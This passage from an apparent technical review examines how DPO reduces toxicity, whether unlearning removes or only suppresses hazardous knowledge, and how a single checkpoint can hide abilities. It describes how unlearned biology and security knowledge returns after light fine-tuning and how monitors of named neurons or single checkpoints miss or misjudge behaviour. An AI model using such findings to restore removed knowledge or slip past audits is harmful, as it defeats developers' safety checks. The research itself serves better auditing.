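Patching all four groups reduced the models' toxicity nearly as much as DPO did, or more. But the test favored this result, because the researchers patched only neurons whose activations had shifted in the direction that reduces toxicity. Even random changes in activation would shift roughly half of all neurons in that direction, and patching only those would probably make the output less toxic.

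The changes to single neurons may have been close to random. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a neuron's activation changed and how closely its value vector matched the probe. The patches show that many small changes outside the named neurons can account for DPO's effect, but not that DPO works through four distinct mechanisms. Any neuron that writes less toxicity falls into one of the four groups by definition, provided its value vector stays nearly the same.

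Another experiment avoids this problem because it uses no information from the DPO-trained models. Yang and colleagues changed activations in the original models by 1%, lowering those of neurons that point towards toxicity and raising those of neurons that point away from it. When they did this to the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe or its opposite, toxicity fell to 0.241 in Llama, the same as after DPO, and below DPO's level in the other three models. General language quality declined somewhat. On a test of how well Llama's continuations matched real Wikipedia text, its score fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. Tiny changes across much of the network are evidently enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, whether or not DPO changes the same neurons.

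The groups depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers tested GPT-2 with three directions, roughly corresponding to obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms, about three-quarters of the value vectors pointed towards at least one direction and away from another. Whether a neuron counts as toxic can therefore depend on the kind of toxic language being measured.

### Why the shares do not add up

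In Llama, the first group patched accounted for 3% of the reduction and the last for 44%, although the groups were about the same size. The researchers reported only one patching order, so the last group was not necessarily more important.

The pattern may arise because the models always output the highest-scoring token in these tests. Suppose an insult leads a harmless word by 1 unit of score, and patching each of four groups reduces that lead by 0.3. Patching any three leaves the insult ahead by 0.1, so the output changes only when the fourth is patched. The groups contribute equally, but a group would get no credit if patched alone and all the credit if patched last.

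The same problem affects the 256 named neurons. Their 3% share in Llama comes from patching them alone, and it might be larger if the other changes were already in place. In Mistral, patching those 256 neurons lowered toxicity more than patching the first group of about 71,000, so a group's share can't be judged from its size either.

### Other ways of naming the important neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, chose neurons differently and traced a much larger share of the improvement to a specific group. They used DPO to make three models of about 7 billion parameters generally less harmful, then ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. At every generated token, they copied the DPO-trained model's activations for the top 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of the total, into the model from before DPO. This reproduced 81–102% of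 the improvement on one set of harmful prompts and 71–82% on another. Doing the same with random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer had no effect.

Judging neurons by the words they promote would have missed many of the top neurons, whose most-promoted tokens had no obvious connection with safety and included conjunctions, closing brackets and words about food. But the result may not carry over to ordinary DPO, which can also change the attention heads. This training could only rescale activations inside the feed-forward blocks, so any effect had to begin with those neurons. *CausalDetox* (2026) reports that a small set of attention heads contributes to toxic output, and an inspector who watches only feed-forward neurons would miss them.

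For some behaviours, a very small group of neurons does seem to matter. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models that accept both text and images refuse harmful requests. They compared each candidate neuron with 300 control neurons and repeated the search to expose backup neurons. They found an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and ablating them lowered the refusal rate for harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search found at most nine neurons per model for harmful images. An auditor who confirmed that the text neurons were working would therefore still know little about how the model responds to images.

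### What a monitor of the toxic neurons would miss

A developer who judged DPO's success in Llama 3.1 8B by patching only the 256 named neurons would see the toxicity score drop from 0.496 to 0.488. The developer might conclude that the training had barely worked, although it had halved the score. An inspector who saw only that the toxic neurons had become less active could make the opposite mistake and assume that the model would stay safe as long as those neurons stayed less active.

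Changes to neurons outside the named group can make a model more toxic again. When Yang and colleagues patched in only the neurons that contributed more to toxicity after DPO, nearly all of them outside that group, the toxicity score rose above its original level in all four models. In Gemma, for example, it rose from 0.488 to 0.686. GPT-2's score rose even more, to 0.853, but the patch also badly damaged its ability to predict ordinary text, which may partly explain the rise. Text prediction hardly worsened in Gemma and Mistral, so their results are better evidence that changes to these neurons can undo the improvement.

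A monitor that tracks only the named neurons could also raise a false alarm. If further training made those neurons as active as they were before DPO, the monitor would flag it, but changes in the rest of the network might still preserve most of the reduction in toxicity. Testing this would require restoring the named neurons' original activations in a DPO-trained model, rather than patching post-DPO activations into the original model.

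### What remains of the 2024 account

Much of the original account still holds. Andrew Lee, its first author, also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which confirmed that DPO hardly changes the value vectors. In GPT-2, the named neurons made up only 0.26% of the neurons but accounted for 24% of the reduction, about 90 times an equal share.

The 2024 explanation for GPT-2 already included a small shift spread over many neurons. Later results suggest that this shift does dampen the toxic neurons, but that most of its effect comes through other neurons. *MetaSteer* (2026) likewise models DPO as adding roughly one fixed direction to the hidden state, but notes that this description can't capture behaviour that depends on context.

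Lee and colleagues also concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, a conclusion that doesn't depend on how much of the reduction came from the named neurons. In Llama 2, they forced open the gates of as few as eight toxic neurons and recovered about 36% of the toxicity that DPO had removed. Tripling the other component of the neurons' activations recovered 48%. Unlike in GPT-2, the recovery was partial, but the model could still write abuse that it no longer produced by default.

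## Whether an unlearned fact is gone

DPO made abusive text rare but left the models able to write it. Unlearning has the more ambitious aim of removing particular knowledge from a model, such as private records or instructions for making a weapon, while keeping the rest. Developers could train a new model from scratch without the unwanted text, but for a large model that costs too much. Instead, they train the existing model a little further and check that it no longer gives the unwanted information.

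When a model stops giving an answer, the knowledge may have been removed from its weights, or it may still be there but suppressed, so that it doesn't reach the output. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further and perhaps bring suppressed knowledge back. Several research groups have tried to distinguish removal from suppression by looking inside the model.

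### The answer behind "forgot"

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to withhold facts on request. Each prompt marked a word to forget, and the models learned to reply "forgot" whenever that word was the answer. Asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, the model replied "forgot" if the prompt marked "Paris" but gave the usual answer if it marked "Japan". On held-out questions about real authors, the smaller Llama 2 model replied "forgot" to 85% of the questions whose answers were marked and answered 80% of the others correctly.

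When the researchers applied the logit lens, "Paris" appeared inside the model with either prompt, while "forgot" appeared only in the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. Someone who tested only the output would have concluded that the model had lost the fact.

The model's behaviour is better evidence than the lens reading that the fact was still there. To reply "forgot" when the marked word is "Paris" but not when it is "Japan", the model has to connect the Eiffel Tower with Paris, so it needs the fact to withhold it. The lens reading is less convincing because "Paris" appeared at the position just before the last one with the first prompt, which contained the word, so the model could have copied it from there.

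On most questions, the lens would not have revealed the fact at any layer. Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers at which the lens's top token was the right answer. The averages for the two 7-billion-parameter models ranged from 0 to 0.42 layers per question. By their definition, even the highest average means that the right answer was never the top token on at least 58% of questions. When the researchers tuned only the last layer, the average was zero in seven of eight tests. They interpret this as more aggressive forgetting, but tuning the last layer leaves every earlier layer unchanged, so a score of zero can't mean that training erased anything from those layers.

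### A reading near zero

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) took low lens readings as evidence of removal. They wanted an unlearning method that works in all of a model's languages, and one of their tests shows why this is hard. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school chemistry questions in seven languages, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained it to unlearn them in Hindi only. Accuracy fell from 64% to 2% in Hindi but didn't change in the other six languages. An auditor who tested the model only in Hindi would have missed knowledge that it still produced in English.

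In the main experiment, the researchers unlearned the questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, changing only one layer's weights each time. Their method, RMU, trains the layer so that hidden states for the unwanted text move towards a fixed random vector, while those for other text stay in place. The accuracies in the table are averages over all seven languages, and the last column gives the lens's probability for the right answer to the chemistry questions in English.

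| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry accuracy | History and law accuracy | Lens probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the questions | 6% | 2% | 23.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 75% | 59% | 29.4% |
| Unlearned at layer 2 | 1% | 22% | 1.4% |
| Unlearned at layer 9 | 1% | 55% | 1.5% |
| Unlearned at layer 16 | 0% | 57% | 2.4% |
| Unlearned at layer 30 | 74% | 59% | 29.4% |

Unlearning at layer 2 ruined the model's performance on the other subjects in languages outside the training set, and unlearning at layer 30 had almost no effect. Li and colleagues got the result they wanted at layers 9 and 16. They conclude from the low lens readings that the knowledge was gone from the model's internal representations rather than just suppressed at the output.

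The first row of the table suggests that unlearning did not simply undo the fine-tuning. Before the model was fine-tuned on these questions, the lens gave the right answers a probability of 23%, close to the 25% expected if the model spread its probability evenly over four options. If unlearning had only reversed the fine-tuning, the probability should have returned to about 23%. Instead it was 1.5%, which suggests that the hidden states no longer look like those of a model choosing between answers. This is expected after training that pushes them towards a random vector.

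The researchers interpreted a similar number differently when they changed layer 2. The lens probability for history and law questions in Hindi fell from 30% to 3.5%, which they took as damage to the model's handling of Hindi, not as the removal of history and law. They had a reason to treat layer 9 differently, since the readings for history and law hardly changed there. But that shows only that the change at layer 9 was specific to chemistry. It could have deleted the chemistry knowledge or just blocked it.

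The change at layer 9 also left the weights of the other 31 layers untouched, so any chemistry knowledge stored in those layers is still there. Li and colleagues do not report testing whether further training brings the answers back.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, also treat moving the hidden states as a way of removing knowledge. Their method starts by finding the layer $\ell^*$ where the activations for the unwanted text, $F$, share the least information with the activations for the text to keep, $R$:

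$$\ell^* = \arg\min_\ell I\big(F^{(\ell)};\, R^{(\ell)}\big)$$

It then trains that layer to move the hidden states for the unwanted text away from their original directions and towards new ones. Hu and colleagues report that the resulting models resist attempts to recover the knowledge. This is better evidence than a lens reading, but it covers only the attempts they made. The training rewards distance from the old hidden states, which a model can reach without losing anything stored in its other layers.

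### Nothing at any layer

Knowledge can survive even when the lens finds nothing at any depth. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied methods closely related to RMU on Zephyr-7B, an open model. They used multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. In one of their methods, training minimises

$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\lVert h - (h_{\text{ref}} + c\,\lambda)\big\rVert^2 + \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{keep}}\big\lVert h - h_{\text{ref}}\big\rVert^2$$

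Here $h$ is an activation in the model being trained, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the same activation in the original model. $\lambda$ is a fixed vector of length one, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and the two $\alpha$s are weights. The first term adds the same large vector to the activations for all the unwanted text. The second term keeps the activations for other text unchanged.

With a random direction for $\lambda$, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.9% to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers used the logit lens to pick the most probable of the four options at each layer, they found no sign of the missing knowledge. Unlike the 1.5% in the multilingual study, these readings looked just like those of a model that lacked the knowledge. Yet after light further training, the model answered 59.0% of the questions correctly.

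The formula suggests how this can happen. Suppose the first two numbers in a hidden state raise the scores of options A and B respectively, and the lens rescales the state to length one, then multiplies by 5 to get the scores. The state (3, 1, 0) gives A a probability of 96%. If unlearning changes the state to (3, 1, 40), A's probability falls to 56%. The 3 and the 1 are still in the state, but rescaling shrinks them so much that the lens gives A and B similar scores. Dang and colleagues describe the added vector as flooding the residual stream.

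In a real model, the lens can also miss a fact because the model never retrieves it. Hidden states show what the model computes for one prompt. If the flood at an early layer stops later layers from looking up a fact, the fact won't appear in any hidden state, even though the weights that store it haven't changed. Reading every layer is therefore still a partial inspection, because it covers only what the model does with the prompts the inspector tried.

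The choice of direction also affected behaviour unrelated to the unwanted knowledge. After training with a direction associated with refusing requests, Llama 3 8B refused every harmless instruction in the test, compared with 4% before. This fits the idea that the training mainly adds a signal. The same researchers accept that their methods may mask knowledge without erasing it.

The researchers also made versions of Zephyr with directions for truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal. After the same light training, these scored 25.3%, 29.1% and 44.8% respectively on the biology questions, so the first two had barely improved. The paper reports full recovery after more training, though still on a small amount of text. An auditor who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone from those two versions.

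### Restoring knowledge or teaching it again

If the text in further training contains the answers, a model that had lost the facts could learn them again, so its recovery would not show whether any had remained. This objection has some force here, because the text set used for unlearning biology includes papers that the benchmark's makers drew on to write the questions.

Other results from Dang and colleagues are hard to explain this way. The model had unlearned biology and computer security together. When the researchers trained the random-direction version on text from just one of these subjects, accuracy also rose in the other. Training on computer security text raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26.8% to 58.1%, although such text can't teach a model biology. One plausible explanation is that the same mask covered both subjects, so weakening it for one weakened it for the other.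 Training on encyclopedia text unrelated to either subject did not restore the knowledge. The effect across subjects was much smaller in the versions made with the other three directions.

The researchers also tried interventions that only removed something from the model. One of these raised all four versions' scores on the biology questions to between 62.5% and 63.8%, almost the original score. It relied on a comparison with the original model, but the change was far too small to contain the answers to 1,273 questions. Much of the knowledge must therefore have remained, at least in these models.

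These results don't show how much of an ordinary recovery comes from fresh teaching. To measure that, a researcher needs a comparison model that never learned the facts, and has to give both models the same further training:

$$\text{restored} = \text{gain of the unlearned model} - \text{gain of the never-taught model}$$

If the unlearned model gains 32 percentage points and the never-taught one gains 5, about 27 points come from something that survived unlearning. The two models should also have the same general capability and learn other new material at the same speed, since unlearning might make a model easier or harder to train. As a second check, the researcher can train on some of the forgotten facts and test only on the others.

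Invented facts would make this control practical. A researcher could save a copy of a model, teach the original some made-up facts, make it unlearn them, and then compare it with the saved copy, which was never taught them. Li and colleagues already had a similar control, the version of Llama 3.1 from before the fine-tuning, although it had probably learned some chemistry in its earlier training.

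### Traces in a network small enough to read

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in two-layer networks whose weights a person can read. Each network learns a logical formula made of several clauses, which are groups of input variables. The network should answer "true" if all the variables in at least one clause are true. After training, certain neurons have clearly positive weights for the variables of a particular clause, so a researcher can see which clauses the network has learned.

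The researchers treated each clause as a concept and used three methods to erase one. They chose settings that made the network stop detecting that clause but still detect the others. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the unwanted clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to detect the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on the other clauses only. The distilled network never learned the clause, so it can serve as the control.

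They then trained each network on examples of the other clauses but none of the erased one. In the table, the change in weights is a cosine distance, where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one. The last two columns give the share of networks that again detected the erased clause in at least 80% of cases within 60 rounds of training.

| Method | Change in the clause's weights | Regained, separate variables | Regained, shared variables |
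|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0.99–1.01 | 0% | 6% |

(The weight changes are for networks whose clauses have no variables in common.)

The first two methods left the clause's weights almost intact, and many of the networks treated with them regained a concept that was absent from the new training data. The distilled networks almost never regained it, which is strong evidence that the others were restoring the concept rather than learning it for the first time.

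Training directly on the erased clause gives a less clear-cut result. Networks that had the clause erased by gradient ascent typically needed 7 rounds to relearn it, those that had it erased with a task vector needed 10, and the distilled networks, which were learning it afresh, needed 17. Because even fresh learning was quick, a researcher who saw only that a network had relearned the clause in 10 rounds could not tell whether the network had ever lost it.

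The distilled networks also have a weakness as a control. When Kodama and colleagues trained them on examples of all the clauses, including the missing one, none learned it within 60 rounds. The researchers suggest that these networks had settled into an arrangement with little room for another clause. If so, comparing the other networks with them somewhat exaggerates how much the others had retained.

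Even inspecting all the weights did not predict which networks would recover the clause. Gradient ascent changed the clause's weights less than the task-vector method did, but the networks it was used on recovered the clause less often.

During recovery, the clause's weights moved almost exactly along the line of the original erasure. Kodama and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks were returning to their old encoding. But the variables within a clause all play the same role, so almost any training will tend to move their weights together. That alone could explain the shared line.

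### Predicting recovery from internal geometry

Nobody can read a language model's weights like this, and a copy of a large model that was never taught the concept would have to be trained from scratch on text that excludes it. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is no definitive way to determine what a model knows. They instead looked in the hidden states for a sign of remaining knowledge that an auditor could measure without trying to recover that knowledge.

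They took a question about a concept, such as Harry Potter, and a version with the identifying names replaced, then subtracted one hidden state from the other:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the original question and $a_i$ is the anonymous version. The subtraction should cancel the wording they share. The researchers expect the differences from many questions to point in similar directions if the model knows the concept, and to scatter if it doesn't.

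In ten models, the differences for Harry Potter were much more alike than those for a set of authors invented for a benchmark, whom no model could know. Some of this contrast may arise because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. The questions about invented authors may involve a wider variety of names, which could scatter the differences whether or not the model knew anyone. The researchers repeated the test with *Star Wars* and with other Harry Potter questions, but they compared both with the same invented authors.

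In a harder test, Peleg and colleagues examined whether scatter predicts recovery after unlearning. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three concepts, then tried to recover the knowledge in four ways. Across 44–45 runs, the best correlations were around 0.5, so the geometry accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how the runs ranked.

The sign of the correlation also depended on the recovery test. When the researchers put examples in the prompt, more scatter went with less recovery (−0.51). For two other tests, the related measures of spread that correlated significantly went with more recovery (+0.45 and +0.48). For the fourth, no measure correlated reliably. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that examples in the prompt work only if the model still has one coherent direction for the concept, while the other attempts work better when there are more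 directions to exploit. Until someone tests this explanation, an auditor who finds widely scattered differences can't tell whether they make the concept harder or easier to recover.

Correlations at single layers were much stronger, reaching −0.85 at layer 29 (11 runs) and −0.89 at layer 28 (15 runs). But these samples are small, and the researchers found the correlations by searching every layer with several measures. The correlations survived a statistical correction for the number of tests, but they need confirming on new models. For one kind of attempt, a measure of spread correlated positively with recovery in the pooled runs (+0.45), while a related measure at layer 30 correlated negatively (−0.83).

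Peleg and colleagues propose using the geometry as a first screen that takes little compute, because they consider intact geometry a strong sign that recovery will succeed. Their own results include an exception, in which gradient ascent stopped Llama 3 8B from answering correctly about a concept but left the geometry almost unchanged, which looks like suppression. Yet gradient ascent was the only method that consistently kept one kind of recovery attempt close to chance in all three models, and another kind never succeeded on Llama 3 8B after any of the unlearning methods. The knowledge may still have been there, but the geometry did not predict whether those attempts would recover it.

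## Judging a model from one training checkpoint

Unlearning can leave knowledge in a model that no longer shows it. In ordinary training, a model can also gain an ability before it displays it, and testing a single checkpoint at that stage will miss the ability. A checkpoint can also look better than it is, since the one with the best test scores in a training run may perform worse after fine-tuning than an earlier one.

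### An image generator with a hidden ability

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many steps, to generate pictures of circles. The models took instructions as numbers for colour and size rather than as words. The training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The researchers then asked for a small blue circle, which was not in the training set.

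They followed each model's progress in what they call concept space, which has one axis for each concept. A separate classifier checked the generated images, and a checkpoint's position showed how often it got the colour right and how often it got the size right. Which concept a model learned first depended on the concept signal, the amount by which the picture changes when the concept does:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

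Here $G$ is the process that turns a list of concept values $z$ into a picture. If the red and blue are similar shades but the two sizes differ a lot, the model learns size first and responds to the request with a small red circle. Later its path through concept space turns sharply towards blue.

Park and colleagues suspected that at this turn the model had become able to vary colour and size independently, even though its pictures were still wrong. To test this, they tried two other ways of asking. In overprompting, they requested a stronger colour than the training instructions had used, such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) for red, green and blue instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). In a latent intervention, they edited the vector $h$ that the model computes from its instructions, adding a direction for "blue" and subtracting one for "large":

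$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

Neither method changes the model's weights. In five runs with different random starts, both methods began to work after around 6,000 training steps. With ordinary instructions, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after around 8,000 steps and others never did. An inspector who gave ordinary instructions to a checkpoint from step 7,000 would have concluded that it couldn't draw small blue circles.

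The same interventions failed on earlier checkpoints, which is good evidence that they revealed an ability the model already had instead of giving it a new one. Overprompting failed early in training even though the researchers reported the best result from five colour settings, which favours success. It is less certain that the model lacked the ability before the turn, because a method they didn't try might have revealed it.

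The researchers also took the part of the final model that processes instructions and put it into earlier checkpoints. In some runs this worked from about the same training step as the other interventions, which suggests that later training mostly connected the instructions to an ability the model already had. It didn't work in other runs, so this explanation may not hold for every run.

Incomplete labels can also hide an ability. In an experiment with circles and triangles, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the labels for red triangles and then asked the model for blue triangles. Overprompting gave 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, but three of the five runs still failed with ordinary instructions after 2,000 steps.

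Even the last checkpoint can mislead. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women in hats. After 2 million steps, it had not learned to produce a woman in a hat from ordinary instructions, but with latent interventions, accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps. Finished language models similarly encode facts that they never state, though in this case the model did produce the missing output.

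### Grokking

A network can also make progress for thousands of steps without any visible change in its test results. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

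Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents the two numbers as angles on a circle, combines the angles, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency $k$, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At $k = 14$, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network avoids this by combining five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the one off by 8 scores only 1.4.

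With this knowledge, the researchers defined two progress measures, quantities that are computed from a network's internals and change gradually as a mechanism forms. Both are versions of the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the scores that depend on $a + b$ at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. This loss falls as the circular method becomes able to solve the task by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

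| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The training loss was also flat during circuit formation. An inspector who tested the network at epoch 9,000 would have seen a model that had memorised its examples and stopped improving, although most of the general method was already in place. The network had yet to lose the memorised answers. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, favoured the circular method because it needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

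Park and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking because the ability to combine concepts appeared suddenly even when they tested for it with interventions, whereas the circular method developed gradually.

### How much hindsight the measures need

Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network. Someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which of the 56 possible frequencies to track, and there are 3.8 million ways to choose five of them.

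They also tracked two quantities that don't require this knowledge. The first, how far the weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, whichever those were, rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test results were already improving. The second, the sum of the squared weights, fell smoothly during circuit formation. That fall would have given an earlier signal, but it doesn't identify what a network is learning. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come.

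A later experiment depended less on hindsight. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and decided before these runs to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that window, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

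At each stage, the researchers also fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden features, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the unseen pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. This test works like a probe, and an inspector can run it without the finished network. But it needs unseen examples with known answers, so it can reveal only abilities the inspector thought to test for.

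The networks trained with unusual updates of fixed length, however small the gradient, so their weights could keep moving while the loss stayed flat. For deeper networks, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose many of the windows after seeing the runs. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have not shown that numerical results about grokking carry over to large language model training, which differs in the amount of data and the number of passes through it.

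### When a jump comes from the scoring

Some sudden improvements come from the way researchers score a test. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, gets about 0.1% of answers right. At 90% per token, it gets about 35% right. Someone who looked only at the score for whole answers would see it stay near zero for much of the training and then rise steeply.

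Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reports of emergent abilities, but not all, because researchers also find sharp changes in continuous measures such as the loss on single examples. An inspector with only one checkpoint can still reduce the risk by recording the probability of the right answer as well as whether the model gave it.

### The same model, trained ten times

A checkpoint from one training run may reveal little about the same stage of another run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they had ten training runs with different random seeds, which set the initial weights, and 154 checkpoints per run.

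In one task, a model read the digits from 1 to 9, then the digits from 1 to 8, and had to predict "9". The researchers counted a run as having learned the task if its final checkpoint ranked the right token first. All ten runs of the 160-million and 410-million parameter models learned it, but some runs of the smaller models never did. The successful runs learned it at widely different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. At around the size of GPT-2 small, many runs also failed to complete the sentence about Mary and John. A circuit found in one network may therefore be absent from another with the same design and training data.

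To save time, Baherwani and colleagues used binary search instead of testing every checkpoint. Binary search tests the middle checkpoint, uses the result to discard half of the range, and repeats. This finds the first success among 154 checkpoints in about eight tests, but only if a model never loses the ability once it has it. They report that they checked this assumption and it held.

If the assumption fails, the search can give the wrong date with no sign of an error. Suppose a model answers correctly at checkpoints 40 to 60, fails from 61 to 99, and succeeds from 100 onwards. A binary search that starts at checkpoint 77 finds a failure, discards everything earlier and eventually returns 100. If the model also failed at the final checkpoint, then under the researchers' definition the ability never emerged. An auditor looking for a dangerous ability would miss it, which would be especially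 serious if the developer had kept or released the intermediate checkpoints.

Some properties come and go during training. Barez and colleagues describe research in which language models' predictions matched human reading times best around the stage when several attention heads became specialised. The match then got worse, even though the models kept improving at predicting text.

The training step at which a model appears to learn a skill also depends on the prompt used to test it. Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task because the step varied between prompts that seemed to require the same skill. For the 410-million-parameter model, they listed the 16 attention heads that mattered most on each copying prompt. When they compared the lists in pairs, an average of 23% of the heads on either list were on both, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The model used some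 of the same heads across prompts, but it would be too simple to say that it "learned to copy at step 50,000".

According to Barez and colleagues, earlier research on repeated Pythia runs found that abilities generally appear at similar stages, though a few runs differ substantially. The study may be easier to reconcile with that finding because scores averaged over many questions would hide much of the variation that a single prompt exposes.

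### What the earlier Pythia checkpoint lacked

The probability of the right token often jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, so Baherwani and colleagues compared the attention patterns on either side of the jump. In the digit task, two heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other attended to the token to copy.

The researchers then ran the earlier checkpoint with some heads' attention patterns replaced by those from the later one. The earlier checkpoint's weights still determined what information those heads could take from each position. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement, and replacing fewer recovered less.

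This is good evidence that the missing attention patterns were limiting the model's performance. But the test was biased towards a large effect, because the researchers chose the heads by how much each one helped on the same prompt. The Pythia patch also imported attention patterns from a later checkpoint, whereas overprompting in the experiments with small blue circles used only what the image generator already had. The earlier Pythia checkpoint did not have a complete ability that only needed a better prompt, and nobody could have applied this patch until the later checkpoint existed.

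### A better checkpoint that makes a worse model

Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. They fine-tune it first, usually to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best pretrained checkpoint also gives the best fine-tuned model.

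Researchers fine-tuned various checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and public checkpoints up to 3 trillion tokens of training text. The model's scores before fine-tuning had improved throughout pretraining. Each checkpoint was fine-tuned on a set of conversations, using the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that worked best for it. Afterward, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on school science questions. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint pretrained on half as much text. Someone who compared the checkpoints only before fine-tuning would have picked the 3-trillion-token one, even though the 2.3-trillion-token one did better on these tests after fine-tuning.

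They call this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss was only 2 or 3%. The effect also depends on the task. When they trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, performance on the new task kept improving with longer pretraining, but some older abilities got worse. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have been trained for long enough. It was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

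To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. The noisy models still improved with longer training up to a point, because the gains from training exceeded the added damage, but beyond that point they got worse.

A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. A two-layer linear network learns features one at a time, strongest first. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of the $n$th feature, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. When the network learns this feature, the loss after adding noise changes by at least

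$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$ and the next feature has a strength of 0.4. Learning it lowers the undisturbed network's loss by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ but raises the loss with noise by at least $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$. The weak features that a network learns late bring little benefit, and each increases the damage from noise.

### Tokens or learning rate

The public OLMo checkpoints can't show whether the amount of text is responsible, because developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this reduction matters more than the number of tokens alone. They estimated a checkpoint's sharpness, or sensitivity to changes in its weights, by adding random noise and measuring how much its predictions changed:

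$$\text{sharpness}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon}\left[D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta+\epsilon}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $p$ for the model's predictions on a text $x$.

The most informative case was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. Its sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. At that point, the model also began to lose much more general ability when fine-tuned. If the number of training tokens were the only cause, both changes should have appeared earlier.

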